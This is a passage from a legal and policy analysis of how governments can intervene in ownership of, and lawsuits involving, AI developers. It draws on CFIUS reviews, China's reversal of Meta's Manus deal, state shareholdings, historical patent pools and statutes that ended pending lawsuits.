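An emergency order can therefore stop an AI developer much more easily than it can keep one going. One letter made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours, and an administrator could just as quickly halt a release, a payment or a merger. To train the next model, he would need the engineers to come to work, the cloud companies to keep supplying chips and the investors to keep paying. If they trusted the founder he had just replaced, he would probably have to negotiate with that founder.

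## Deciding who may own an AI developer

At Nexperia, the Dutch authorities acted after the owner and the managers had fallen out. A government can act earlier by blocking a buyer from taking control of a company. It can also take shares in the company itself, which gives it a financial interest in every later lawsuit against the company.

### How CFIUS works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the Defense, Commerce and Justice departments. Congress amended the Defense Production Act in 1988 to let the president block such purchases, at a time when Japanese companies were buying American defence suppliers.

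Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a "foreign person" control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the owner uses it. Since 2018, CFIUS may also review foreign investments that don't give control, if the company handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also stand to get a seat or an observer on the board, non-public technical information, or a say in certain decisions. Most leading AI developers probably qualify as companies that handle sensitive personal data, because they store the private conversations of millions of Americans.

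A review has up to four steps:

1. The companies notify CFIUS. This is usually voluntary, but once CFIUS has cleared a deal it can rarely reopen it, whereas it can review a deal that nobody notified years later. It can also start a review itself.
2. CFIUS has 45 days to assess the risk, with the help of a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence.
3. If a risk remains, CFIUS investigates for up to another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. It can suspend the deal in the meantime and negotiate conditions.
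4. If conditions would not remove the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

The president can block a deal only if he finds credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and judges that other laws do not give him adequate power to address the threat. Courts cannot review these findings, although *Ralls* allows them to review the procedure.

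Presidents rarely prohibit deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists 11 presidential prohibitions as of April 2026, two of which the government never enforced. In 2024, companies made 325 filings. CFIUS imposed conditions in 25 cases, and companies abandoned seven deals over its concerns. Most of its influence therefore comes from negotiation. Outsiders seldom see these negotiations because CFIUS will not confirm or deny that anyone has notified it of a deal.

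### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

In November 2017 Broadcom, a chip maker then based in Singapore, offered to buy Qualcomm. Qualcomm's directors refused, so Broadcom nominated its own candidates for a majority of the board. By March 2018 the bid was worth $117 billion (BNN Bloomberg, 2018), and Qualcomm's shareholders were about to vote on who should run the company.

Qualcomm had notified CFIUS without Broadcom's knowledge. Members of Congress also urged the committee to act, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom Qualcomm Fight* (2018). Just before Qualcomm's board election, CFIUS ordered the company to postpone it for at least 30 days. Sheppard Mullin's *Why CFIUS Intervened In Broadcom* described the secret filing as highly unusual and said it was even stranger that CFIUS had interfered in a board election because the new directors might later approve a sale. Kirkland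 & Ellis thought there was a plausible argument that CFIUS had exceeded its authority. Five months after the order, Congress gave CFIUS an express power to suspend deals under review.

The Treasury Department (2018) explained the committee's concerns in a letter to both companies. The committee expected Broadcom to run Qualcomm in a "private equity" style, cutting long-term research to raise short-term profits. Qualcomm would then lose ground to Huawei in setting 5G standards. Defence officials repeated this argument in the FTC's case in 2019. The committee also worried about Qualcomm's classified contracts and Broadcom's relationships with unnamed foreign companies.

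On 12 March President Trump ordered Broadcom and Qualcomm to "immediately and permanently abandon the proposed takeover", according to Dechert's *Trump Administration Blocks Broadcom’s Attempted Takeover of Qualcomm*. He also barred Broadcom's candidates from standing for Qualcomm's board, and shareholders never voted on them.

Much of the letter's reasoning had little to do with Broadcom being foreign. Freshfields' *President Trump Blocks Broadcom Takeover of Qualcomm Despite Re-Domiciliation Efforts* (2018) noted that an American private equity firm could also have loaded Qualcomm with debt or changed its licensing practices, and CFIUS could not have stopped it. Broadcom was weeks away from moving its legal home to the United States. If it had moved before bidding, the president would probably have needed a different law to block the takeover.

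CFIUS also objected to changes in Qualcomm's licensing practices, although the FTC was already suing to make Qualcomm change them. In 2019 the FTC could challenge the 5G argument in court. Broadcom could argue with CFIUS, but once the president had made his findings, no court could review whether the evidence supported them.

The case fits the idea that a government will intervene directly in ownership when a foreign party may gain control. It fits less well with the idea that political access decides the outcome, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had announced the company's move to America beside Trump in the Oval Office four months before the order.

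### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer within days. If the board had been inclined to accept, and federal officials had feared that Musk would slow OpenAI's research or merge the company into xAI, their concern would have resembled the one about Broadcom. But CFIUS could not have acted on it, because Musk is an American citizen and xAI is an American company.

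Musk's foreign backers would have given CFIUS limited grounds to intervene. One of the firms in his group, Vy Capital, is based in Dubai, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in xAI. If one of these investors had received a board seat or access to OpenAI's technical secrets, CFIUS could have reviewed that investor's stake. It could have required the investor to give up those rights, or the president could have excluded the investor. Musk could then have raised the money elsewhere and continued. A foreign limited partner in an American-managed fund generally escapes review if it has no control over the fund and no access to the technology.

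CFIUS would have had jurisdiction over a Musk-led takeover of OpenAI only if a foreign backer would have had power over the company's important decisions, or if Musk had been acting on behalf of one. There is no public evidence of either.

Other officials had more power over the bid. Antitrust enforcers could have sued to stop a merger of two competing AI developers, but they would have had to persuade a judge that it would harm competition. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected that the price was too low for a charity's assets, but they too would have needed reasons that a court could test.

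OpenAI was in some ways more exposed to CFIUS than Musk was. The Japanese company SoftBank led its $40 billion funding round in 2025, and CFIUS can review a foreign investor's stake if it comes with certain kinds of access. The government could have helped Musk by making trouble for OpenAI's investors more easily than it could have helped OpenAI by stopping Musk. Musk was also working for the president at the time, so any referral would have gone to the administration he worked for.

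### China and the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, began the work in China, released the product in March 2025 and moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

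The buyer and seller agreed, so this was not a private dispute, but it shows how far a government's power can extend when it cares who owns an AI company.

China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), China had never before used its foreign-investment review to unwind a completed deal.

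It was not obvious that China had jurisdiction, because Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* reconstructs the likely argument, which it presents as an inference. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. The agency banned the purchase of the Manus "project", a wider term than shares in a company, and a Beijing company had done the early research. On this reading, Meta had indirectly taken control of a Chinese business.

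China's commerce ministry had said in January that it would check the deal against rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. O'Melveny explains that those rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. Officials might have been able to reverse it under competition law, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. The security review required neither, and the parties cannot appeal its result.

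In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) compares China's investment review with CFIUS. Both systems give officials wide discretion to clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. Both apply only to foreign investors, so neither could be used against a domestic bidder like Musk. But an American president must at least make the two findings that Congress requires, while the Chinese agency disclosed nothing about its reasoning.

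China also had direct power over the founders. Officials summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing for questioning in March and barred them from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. That may help explain why Meta complied, even though China already blocks its consumer apps. Meta also sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, which gave it another reason to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

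By June, Meta had ended its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, some of Manus's former investors bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). If the lower estimates of the original price are right, Meta recovered most of its money. Manus then told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the sale to Meta (China Daily, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). Users could back up this data first and restore it two days later.

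Chinese law calls for restoring the position before the investment, but Manus's ownership did not return to what it had been. The American venture capital firm Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, did not join the buyback. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. China's order therefore removed the American buyer and, in effect, Benchmark as well.

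### The state as part-owner

A government can also attach a shareholding to its approval. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. President Trump reopened the review and let the purchase go ahead in June, after the companies gave the government a golden share. It carries no right to profits. But US Steel needs the consent of the president, or of someone he names, before it can:

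- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or its legal home abroad;
- change its name;
- cut or delay the investment that Nippon promised;
- move production or jobs out of the country;
- close or idle certain plants ahead of agreed dates.

In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use his veto.

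A government's golden share in an AI developer might let it veto moving model weights abroad, selling control of the company, or withdrawing a model from the armed forces. It could also affect a lawsuit. If the government could veto closing xAI's facilities, xAI would need federal consent to promise the NAACP that it would shut down its turbines, so the NAACP would in effect be negotiating with the government too. The veto would not stop Judge Brown from ordering a shutdown, because it would apply only to the company's own decisions.

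In August 2025 the government converted federal grants due to the chip maker Intel into ordinary shares in the company. The grants were mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories. At $20.47 a share, the government received a 9.9% stake worth about $8.9 billion. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by early July 2026, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion.

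Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that every leading American AI developer, including his own, give 5% of its shares to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. None of the other developers had agreed to take part.

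*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go to a public fund, which would get votes and board seats. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised each American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. Because most of the companies are still losing money, it would be hard for the fund to pay this without selling shares.

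| | What the government gets | Its say in decisions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | One golden share, no profits | Veto over named decisions | In force |
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | Few independent votes, no board seat | In force, but a lawsuit argues that Congress had to authorise it |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of each leading developer | Undecided | Preliminary talks in July; no agreement seems to have followed |
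| Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest AI companies | Votes and board seats | Not passed |

The federal stake in Intel had at least some basis in money Congress had already approved. OpenAI is not giving up a grant, so a deal would probably need a new law. According to American Action Forum's *AI*, Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for investing, selling and spending the proceeds. Patterson and Mallaby write in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would also give federal stakes a legal framework.

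### What a stake changes when the company is sued

A shareholder's loss is its percentage of the company multiplied by the fall in the company's value. Suppose OpenAI is worth $852 billion and the government owns 5%. If a court orders OpenAI to pay $134 billion, the highest figure that Musk's expert gave, and the company's value falls by the same amount, the government's stake loses $6.7 billion, falling from $42.6 billion to $35.9 billion. This is an upper limit on the loss from the payment alone, because part of Musk's claim was against Microsoft.

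The stake also changes in value before any judgment, because investors react to the odds. Each percentage-point drop in the chance of a $134 billion loss adds about $1.34 billion to the value of the company and $67 million to the value of a 5% stake. In the hypothetical settlement example, the government's filing saved the developer $2.4 billion. A government that owned 5% of the developer would gain $120 million from its own filing, or $1.2 billion with Sanders's 50%.

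The Justice Department would decide whether to file that brief. Section 517 requires only an interest of the United States, and a block of shares is one. The department would not have to invoke national security or the public interest, though it would no doubt prefer to. A lower settlement would come at the plaintiff's expense and partly benefit the government.

The Treasury already has a financial interest in every profitable company, through corporate tax at 21%. If a profitable developer pays $2.4 billion less to settle a commercial claim, it deducts less and owes about $0.5 billion more in tax. But the plaintiff usually has less taxable income as a result, so the Treasury loses roughly as much tax from the plaintiff. If the government owned shares in the developer, the smaller settlement would also benefit it as a shareholder, and no similar loss would offset that gain unless it owned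 part of the plaintiff too.

Altman's plan might make the government neutral in disputes between developers. If it owned 5% of both xAI and OpenAI, damages that one paid the other would not change the total value of its stakes. It would want the two to settle cheaply and would oppose any injunction that reduced their combined value. But it would have a financial reason to side with the industry against everyone else, including authors, newspapers and people who live near data centres. American Action Forum argues that government directors on several boards could also weaken competition, because they would all represent the same owner and could steer rivals towards common decisions. The ban on interlocking directorates addresses this danger, which the government itself raised in Musk's case.

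These sums are tiny compared with the federal budget, and a career lawyer at the Justice Department gains nothing if OpenAI's shares rise. The pressure is more likely to come from politicians who treat the value of the stake as an achievement. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that Trump pointed to the Intel deal and then said he "should be a stockbroker". Patterson and Mallaby describe reports that Lutnick called other technology executives and urged them to buy from Intel. An official who makes such calls might also ask the Justice Department to help in court.

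A government stake might lower settlements even if the department never files anything. Mallaby thinks Altman's offer is meant to signal to investors that the government is on OpenAI's side and will send it business. Plaintiffs could likewise conclude that the government would side with OpenAI in court, and settle for less.

It is hard to say how much difference a government stake would make, because the Justice Department has already supported AI developers without one. It backed OpenAI on copyright and tried to end the NAACP's suit against xAI, though no one has reported that the government owned part of either company. Intel offers a better test. If the department began filing in Intel's patent and contract cases more often than in those of similar chip makers, that would be reasonable evidence that ownership matters.

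### Safeguards

Non-voting shares would keep officials from running the company through its board. But in a lawsuit against the company, the government would still gain if the plaintiff lost, and it could still try to influence the court through its lawyers. The government's stake in Intel is already largely passive, yet Lutnick still promoted the company.

An independent fund would separate the people who manage the shares from the Justice Department lawyers who write briefs. Its managers could publish their own accounts and refuse to discuss litigation with the department. But a president who can dismiss the managers can still put pressure on them, and he also controls the department. Officials would also know that a court defeat for the industry would reduce the value of a fund that pays voters a dividend.

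Putting the shares directly into household accounts, an option Axios mentions, would end the government's ownership of them but would disqualify judges with such accounts from the developer's cases. A federal judge must withdraw from a case if she, her spouse or a minor child at home owns even one share in a party. The rule makes an exception for a common investment fund that the judge does not manage, so to avoid this the accounts would need to hold units in a fund.

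Recusal rules could keep officials who handle the government's shares out of decisions about lawsuits. Existing federal law mainly covers an official's own financial interests, those of close family, and those of organisations the official works for or helps to run outside government. It does not treat the government's shares as a conflict, so Congress would have to write a new rule. Even then, the attorney general and the president would oversee both the officials who handle the shares and those who decide about lawsuits. A stricter rule could bar the Justice Department from filing in cases involving companies the government partly owns. But then the department couldn't file even when a shutdown really would interrupt a military system, or when it wanted to support the plaintiff, as it did on several legal points in Musk's antitrust case.

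Disclosure is easier and probably more useful. In every brief it files in such a case, the federal government could state the size of its stake, estimate what the ruling would be worth to it, and name anyone at the company who asked for the filing. The judge could then discount the government's view of the public interest accordingly. But disclosure would not help when the government does nothing. If the EPA declined to enforce pollution limits against a company that the Treasury partly owned, it would file no brief in which to disclose the conflict.

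The government could also set a date to sell its shares. Patterson and Mallaby recall that after the 2008 financial crisis it owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and that it had sold both holdings within about five years. A deadline limits the conflict to a known period, and it suited those emergency rescues. Altman and Sanders both want a fund that lets the public share in the industry's long-term growth, so selling the shares early would defeat their purpose.

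## Ending a dispute by brokered deal or by statute

A government can also end a private dispute without waiting for a court. It can push both sides into an agreement, as American officials did with aircraft makers in 1917. Or it can change the law they are fighting over, as Congress did in 2008 for telephone companies whose customers had sued them. Companies have to agree to a deal, even if only because the alternative is worse. Congress can pass a statute without either side's consent, but the Constitution limits what it can take from people who have already sued.

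### The aircraft patent pool

Orville and Wilbur Wright kept their aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the edges of the wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a rival builder, used hinged flaps. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and Orville won in 1914, after Wilbur's death. Curtiss's lawyer then had him make a small change to the controls, which forced the Wright company to start its lawsuit again, according to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988). Orville sold his stake in the company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 per plane from other manufacturers, some of which paid.

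The United States was about to enter the First World War and needed aircraft. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked the manufacturers to settle, and a federal aviation committee then proposed that they pool their patents. The committee offered a royalty of 1.25%, against the 5% that Wright-Martin wanted, and promised more orders, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. Congress supplied the threat by passing legislation that would have condemned the patents, as a government condemns land it needs for a road. Wright-Martin gave in, and the pool began in July on these terms:

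- Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every plane it built.
- Of the $200, Wright-Martin received $135 until it had collected $2 million or its patent expired.
- Curtiss's company received $40, rising to $175 once the Wright payments stopped. It had the same $2 million limit, and its patent expired in 1933.
- The association that ran the pool kept $25.
- Members could use each other's remaining patents free. A new patent earned a royalty only if a board of three arbitrators considered it a significant advance.

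The navy secretary soon raised the possibility of condemnation again, and the members halved the fee. By 1933 the pool had paid out $4.36 million in royalties, including $2 million each to the Wright and Curtiss companies, even though Curtiss had lost to the Wrights in court. The other manufacturers gained because they could build planes without fear of a lawsuit. Wright-Martin's shareholders gave up most of what they had demanded, and the government, as the main customer, presumably paid much of the fee through the price of its planes.

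Historians disagree about whether the patents had held back production. Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that officials invented the problem to get the patents cheaply. In a summary for Oxford University Press' blog, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), they point out that the Wrights had licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from building planes. They also complain that the pool gave the patent's owner a royalty of only 1%, when Congress treated 5% as fair for enemy-owned patents. The 1% is roughly right for the reduced fee. Britain paid $7,675 each for Curtiss trainers in 1916, according to *An Industry Worth Protecting* (2022), so the original royalty of $135 was 1.8% of the price and the reduced royalty was 0.9%.

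A lawyer for a technology industry association replied in Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), citing a December 1916 New York Times report that Wright-Martin demanded at least $10,000 a year from each manufacturer. Wright-Martin's president said that companies unable to pay that "cannot make good airplanes".

The newspaper report shows that the demand was real, but not that anyone stopped building planes because of it. Bittlingmayer writes that some companies were reluctant to take government contracts for fear of being sued, but he relies on a general's testimony and a court decision from the 1930s. The patents probably made planes more expensive and contracts riskier. The evidence that they seriously limited production is weak, and the officials who claimed they did were also negotiating the price.

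The effect on competition is disputed too. The Justice Department sued in 1972, arguing that companies had less reason to invent things they would have to share, and the patent pool ended in a 1975 settlement. Bittlingmayer doubts that it did much harm. Douglas's share of the American airline fleet rose from nothing in 1932 to 93% in 1944 and fell to 27% by 1965, which does not look like a cartel. Outsiders had more reason to complain, because after the First World War, when Congress declined to protect the industry from cheap British surplus planes, American manufacturers used the Wright patent to keep them out.

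### The radio patents and RCA

In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to give the British company Marconi exclusive use of its alternator, the best long-distance radio transmitter of the time. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and the US Navy did not want it to dominate radio as well. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Rear Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper talked General Electric's directors out of the deal. They appealed to the directors' patriotism, and Bullard said that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. The Navy was also an important customer.

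General Electric now had no buyer for a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop, so it created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to use the machine. RCA took over Marconi's American subsidiary. The British parent sold its shares partly because it believed Congress might ban foreign ownership of radio stations. RCA's founding documents limited foreigners to 20% of the voting shares, and a naval officer attended board meetings.

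The Navy then turned to the vacuum tube, which amplified radio signals. Several companies held patents on it, and none could legally make the best version without the others. They had made it during the war only because the government took responsibility for infringement. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to General Electric and the telephone company AT&T asking for an immediate solution. In July the two companies agreed to share their patents with each other and with RCA. Westinghouse, which had bought competing patents, joined the following year.

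The Navy had expected RCA to make the tubes widely available, but RCA refused to sell them to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not lease its equipment or use its maintenance service. Hooper complained in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were trying to establish a monopoly. Howeth, a retired naval captain, blames managers who had come from Marconi, but a company that controlled the patents and had no duty to license them could be expected to behave this way whoever ran it. The Navy and General Electric had drafted a charter that would have given RCA a monopoly over long-distance radio and, in return, required it to license reputable manufacturers freely. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels would not sign it without consulting his colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress, so General Electric went ahead without a charter, and the government got American ownership of RCA but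 no promise about licences.

Public broadcasting, which the parties to the 1920 agreement had not anticipated, made the patents far more valuable. According to Time's *RPA v. RCA*, RCA eventually held some 4,000 patents and required licensed manufacturers to fit only RCA tubes in their radios, until a court ruled that this broke antitrust law. The Justice Department sued RCA and its partners in 1930. In 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their RCA shares and withdraw their directors, under a consent decree that the federal court in Delaware entered in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*. The decree also stopped the companies from enforcing exclusive rights under their patent agreements. Time's *Big Pool Punned* put the two companies' combined holding at 51% and reported that the minimum royalty for outsiders had fallen from $100,000 to $10,000 since the suit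 began. Until then, rival manufacturers, and probably their customers, had paid for the Navy's deal.

### Rolls-Royce and Lockheed

In 1968 the British company Rolls-Royce agreed to supply RB211 engines for the TriStar, a new airliner from the American manufacturer Lockheed. By September 1970 the estimated development cost had nearly doubled to £170.3 million, and each engine would cost more to make than Lockheed was due to pay for it, according to Grace's Guide. Rolls-Royce went into receivership, a form of insolvency, on 4 February 1971.

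The British government let Rolls-Royce fail and bought its aero-engine business through a new state-owned company, which had never signed the contract with Lockheed. Lockheed could claim damages from the bankrupt company, but it had to negotiate again to get the RB211 engines its TriStar had been designed around. Time's *Rolls-Royce* reported that the Cabinet had decided to abandon the engine if Lockheed would not accept new terms. In Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister Frederick Corfield said the price was a matter for the government "since it is Government money".

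Corfield also feared that Britain would pay for the engine and then see Lockheed collapse, so he wanted an American guarantee. In August 1971 Congress agreed, by a one-vote margin in the Senate, to guarantee up to $250 million in loans to large companies in trouble. Lockheed was the only company to apply, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The two sides signed a new engine contract in September.

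Hansard (1972) records that Corfield expected the 555 engines the government was funding to cost an average of about £500,000 each. The size of the increase is uncertain because sources differ on the original price. Grace's Guide gives it as £230,375, but Time's figures imply about $840,000, or £350,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Lockheed and its airline customers therefore paid roughly between 40% more and twice as much, and received their planes late.

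British taxpayers paid as well. In January 1972 the government estimated its cost at £170 million. Hansard (1974) gives a lower estimate, even though the government had by then agreed to contribute up to £20 million towards warranty claims. The government was also due to receive 7% of the price of each later engine. The American government made money, collecting about $26.5 million in fees by the time the guarantee ended in 1977, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*.

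Rolls-Royce remained the TriStar's only engine supplier until production ended in 1983, according to National Academies Press. Lockheed sold too few TriStars to recover its costs and stopped making airliners. The rescue preserved a competitor to McDonnell Douglas's similar DC-10, but the market was arguably too small for both.

A government could use the same method on an insolvent AI developer. It could buy the models and data centres without taking on the old contracts, and offer the cloud companies new terms. American bankruptcy judges often let a buyer take assets free of most earlier claims, but a buyer that kept copying the same books would face new copyright claims.

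### Immunity for the telephone companies

In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency had been intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and other companies for helping. One of the laws they relied on sets minimum damages of $1,000 a person, so the companies could have owed billions. The government joined the AT&T case and claimed the state secrets privilege, but Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco refused to dismiss it. While his ruling was on appeal, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which dealt with the lawsuits in section 802:

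1. The Attorney General certifies to the judge that the company falls into one of five categories. The one written for these lawsuits covers help with a programme that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. The company must have received a written request saying that the president had authorised the programme and that officials had found it lawful. Another category covers companies that did not help at all.
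2. The judge must dismiss the suit unless the certification lacks substantial evidence.
3. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the evidence in private. Her public order may not reveal which category applied.

A customer could therefore lose without finding out whether the company had handed anything over. Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009.

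The Ninth Circuit upheld section 802 in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011). The customers argued that Congress had given away its own power by letting the Attorney General choose which lawsuits to end. The court held that Congress had guided him adequately by defining the categories. It also found that judges still had a real role because they reviewed the evidence, and that the procedure was fair enough to satisfy the Fifth Amendment. Customers could still sue the government, and the court revived one such case the same day. That case failed a decade later because the plaintiffs could not prove, with the evidence available to them, that the agency had intercepted their messages.

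The companies had a reasonable claim to protection, because officials had assured them in writing that the programme was lawful. A supplier that obeys a priority order under the Defense Production Act gets similar protection. But Congress granted the immunity after the companies had complied, which may encourage companies to comply with doubtful requests, expecting immunity later. Qwest, a telephone company that reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records, gained nothing by refusing.

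### Suspending the claims against Iran

Presidents have occasionally ended private lawsuits without a new statute. In November 1979 Iranian militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran, and President Carter froze Iran's assets. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, sued Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million in unpaid fees and obtained court orders that held Iranian bank assets as security. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, and in exchange the United States promised to end such lawsuits and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. President Reagan suspended the claims a month later.

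The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). A 1977 emergency law allowed the president to cancel the court orders that held Iran's assets as security for the claims, but no law expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits. The Court found that Congress had consented by long accepting presidents' settlements of Americans' claims against foreign governments. It also stressed that the claimants could take their claims to the tribunal instead. Iran put $1 billion into an account to pay awards, and the tribunal has since awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. If the suspension still left Dames & Moore worse off, the company could ask the Court of Claims for compensation.

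A president could not use this precedent to suspend the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Court based its decision on a long practice of settling foreign claims, which it described in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) as covering only a "narrow set of circumstances". An American publisher's claim against a Chinese AI developer would be a closer match, especially if the president gave it up as part of an agreement with Beijing.

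### What Congress cannot undo

Congress can change the law that governs a lawsuit until the last appeal is over, and judges must then apply the new law. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot reopen a case after that point. A federal court had dismissed a group of investors' fraud claims because they were filed too late, and the investors had not appealed. Congress then passed a law reviving claims like theirs. The Court struck it down by seven votes to two because the Constitution gives courts the power to make final decisions that Congress cannot override. If Musk's appeal fails, Congress could not revive his charity claims by giving him more time to sue.

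Congress can override an injunction by changing the law, because an injunction controls future conduct. In the 1850s the Supreme Court ordered a company to remove or raise a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling because it obstructed boats. Congress then declared the bridge lawful, and the Court accepted that the order no longer had force. If a court permanently banned OpenAI from training on newspapers, Congress could likewise lift the ban by legalising the training, but it could not make the newspapers return damages they had already won in a final judgment.

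In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court voted six to two to uphold a law written for a single case. More than 1,000 victims of terrorism and their relatives had won judgments against Iran and wanted to collect from about $1.75 billion held in New York for Iran's central bank. Congress's 2012 law made those assets available and identified the case by its docket number. The majority reasoned that Congress had set a new legal standard, which the judge still had to apply to the facts. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that the facts were not in doubt, so Congress had in effect picked the winner. The majority relied partly on the political branches' authority over foreign affairs, which would not support a statute about American authors.

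The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. This rule gives little protection to a pending lawsuit. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld a law that ended shooting victims' suits against gun companies, reasoning that a person has no vested property right in a claim until a final judgment. But a copyright exists whether or not its owner sues, so it is harder to say whether a law that narrowed what copyright covers would take property.

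### Ending the training-data suits by statute

The copyright suits against OpenAI in New York have not reached judgment, so Congress could still change the law that Judge Stein will apply.

| What Congress could pass | Effect on the pending suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training is not infringement | Ends the claims about training, but not claims about pirated copies or the model's answers unless the law covers them too | Copyright owners might demand compensation |
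| A compulsory licence at a fixed rate | Replaces damages with a fee, if the law covers past copying | Setting the rate and finding the owners |
| Immunity on the Attorney General's certificate, as in 2008 | Ends suits against developers that meet the conditions | Developers did not train their commercial models at the government's request |
| Training requires consent | Helps the plaintiffs, if the law covers past copying | Punishing companies for copying that may have been legal at the time |

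Copyright owners would probably struggle to win compensation for a law that legalised unlicensed training. When a law reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts consider how much the owner lost and whether the owner had reasonably relied on the old rules. A newspaper could still sell subscriptions and stop competitors from reprinting its articles. Its case would be stronger if Stein had already ruled that training requires a licence, or if it had already sold such licences. A developer that wants a statute therefore has a reason to get it before the courts rule.

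A compulsory licence would reduce the risk of such claims because the owners would be paid. Congress created one for recorded music in 1909, at two cents a copy. If Congress set a rate of $5 a work for training, the news publishers would receive $54 million for their 10.8 million works. Minimum statutory damages could in principle reach $8.1 billion. As in the aircraft pool, the outcome would depend almost entirely on who set the rate and what they threatened as the alternative.

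Foreign governments could also object, because the United States has promised in trade agreements to limit exceptions to copyright. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The United States paid about $3.3 million in a temporary settlement and kept the law. An exception for AI training could affect far more money.

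The Trump administration has not asked Congress for any of these laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that training is legal, but it also acknowledges "arguments to the contrary" and supports leaving the question to the courts. It asks Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision. The administration was itself willing to take part in the dispute, however. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted the framework's view on training to Stein and left out the acknowledgement.

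The framework does suggest that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI developers as a group. Competing publishers that agree on a price can break antitrust law, so they would need an exemption. But the White House does not want the law to specify whether or when a developer needs a licence. If the courts decide that training is fair use, the owners could still bargain together, but developers would have little reason to pay them for training. Publishers could still charge for access to paywalled articles or live news, as some already do.

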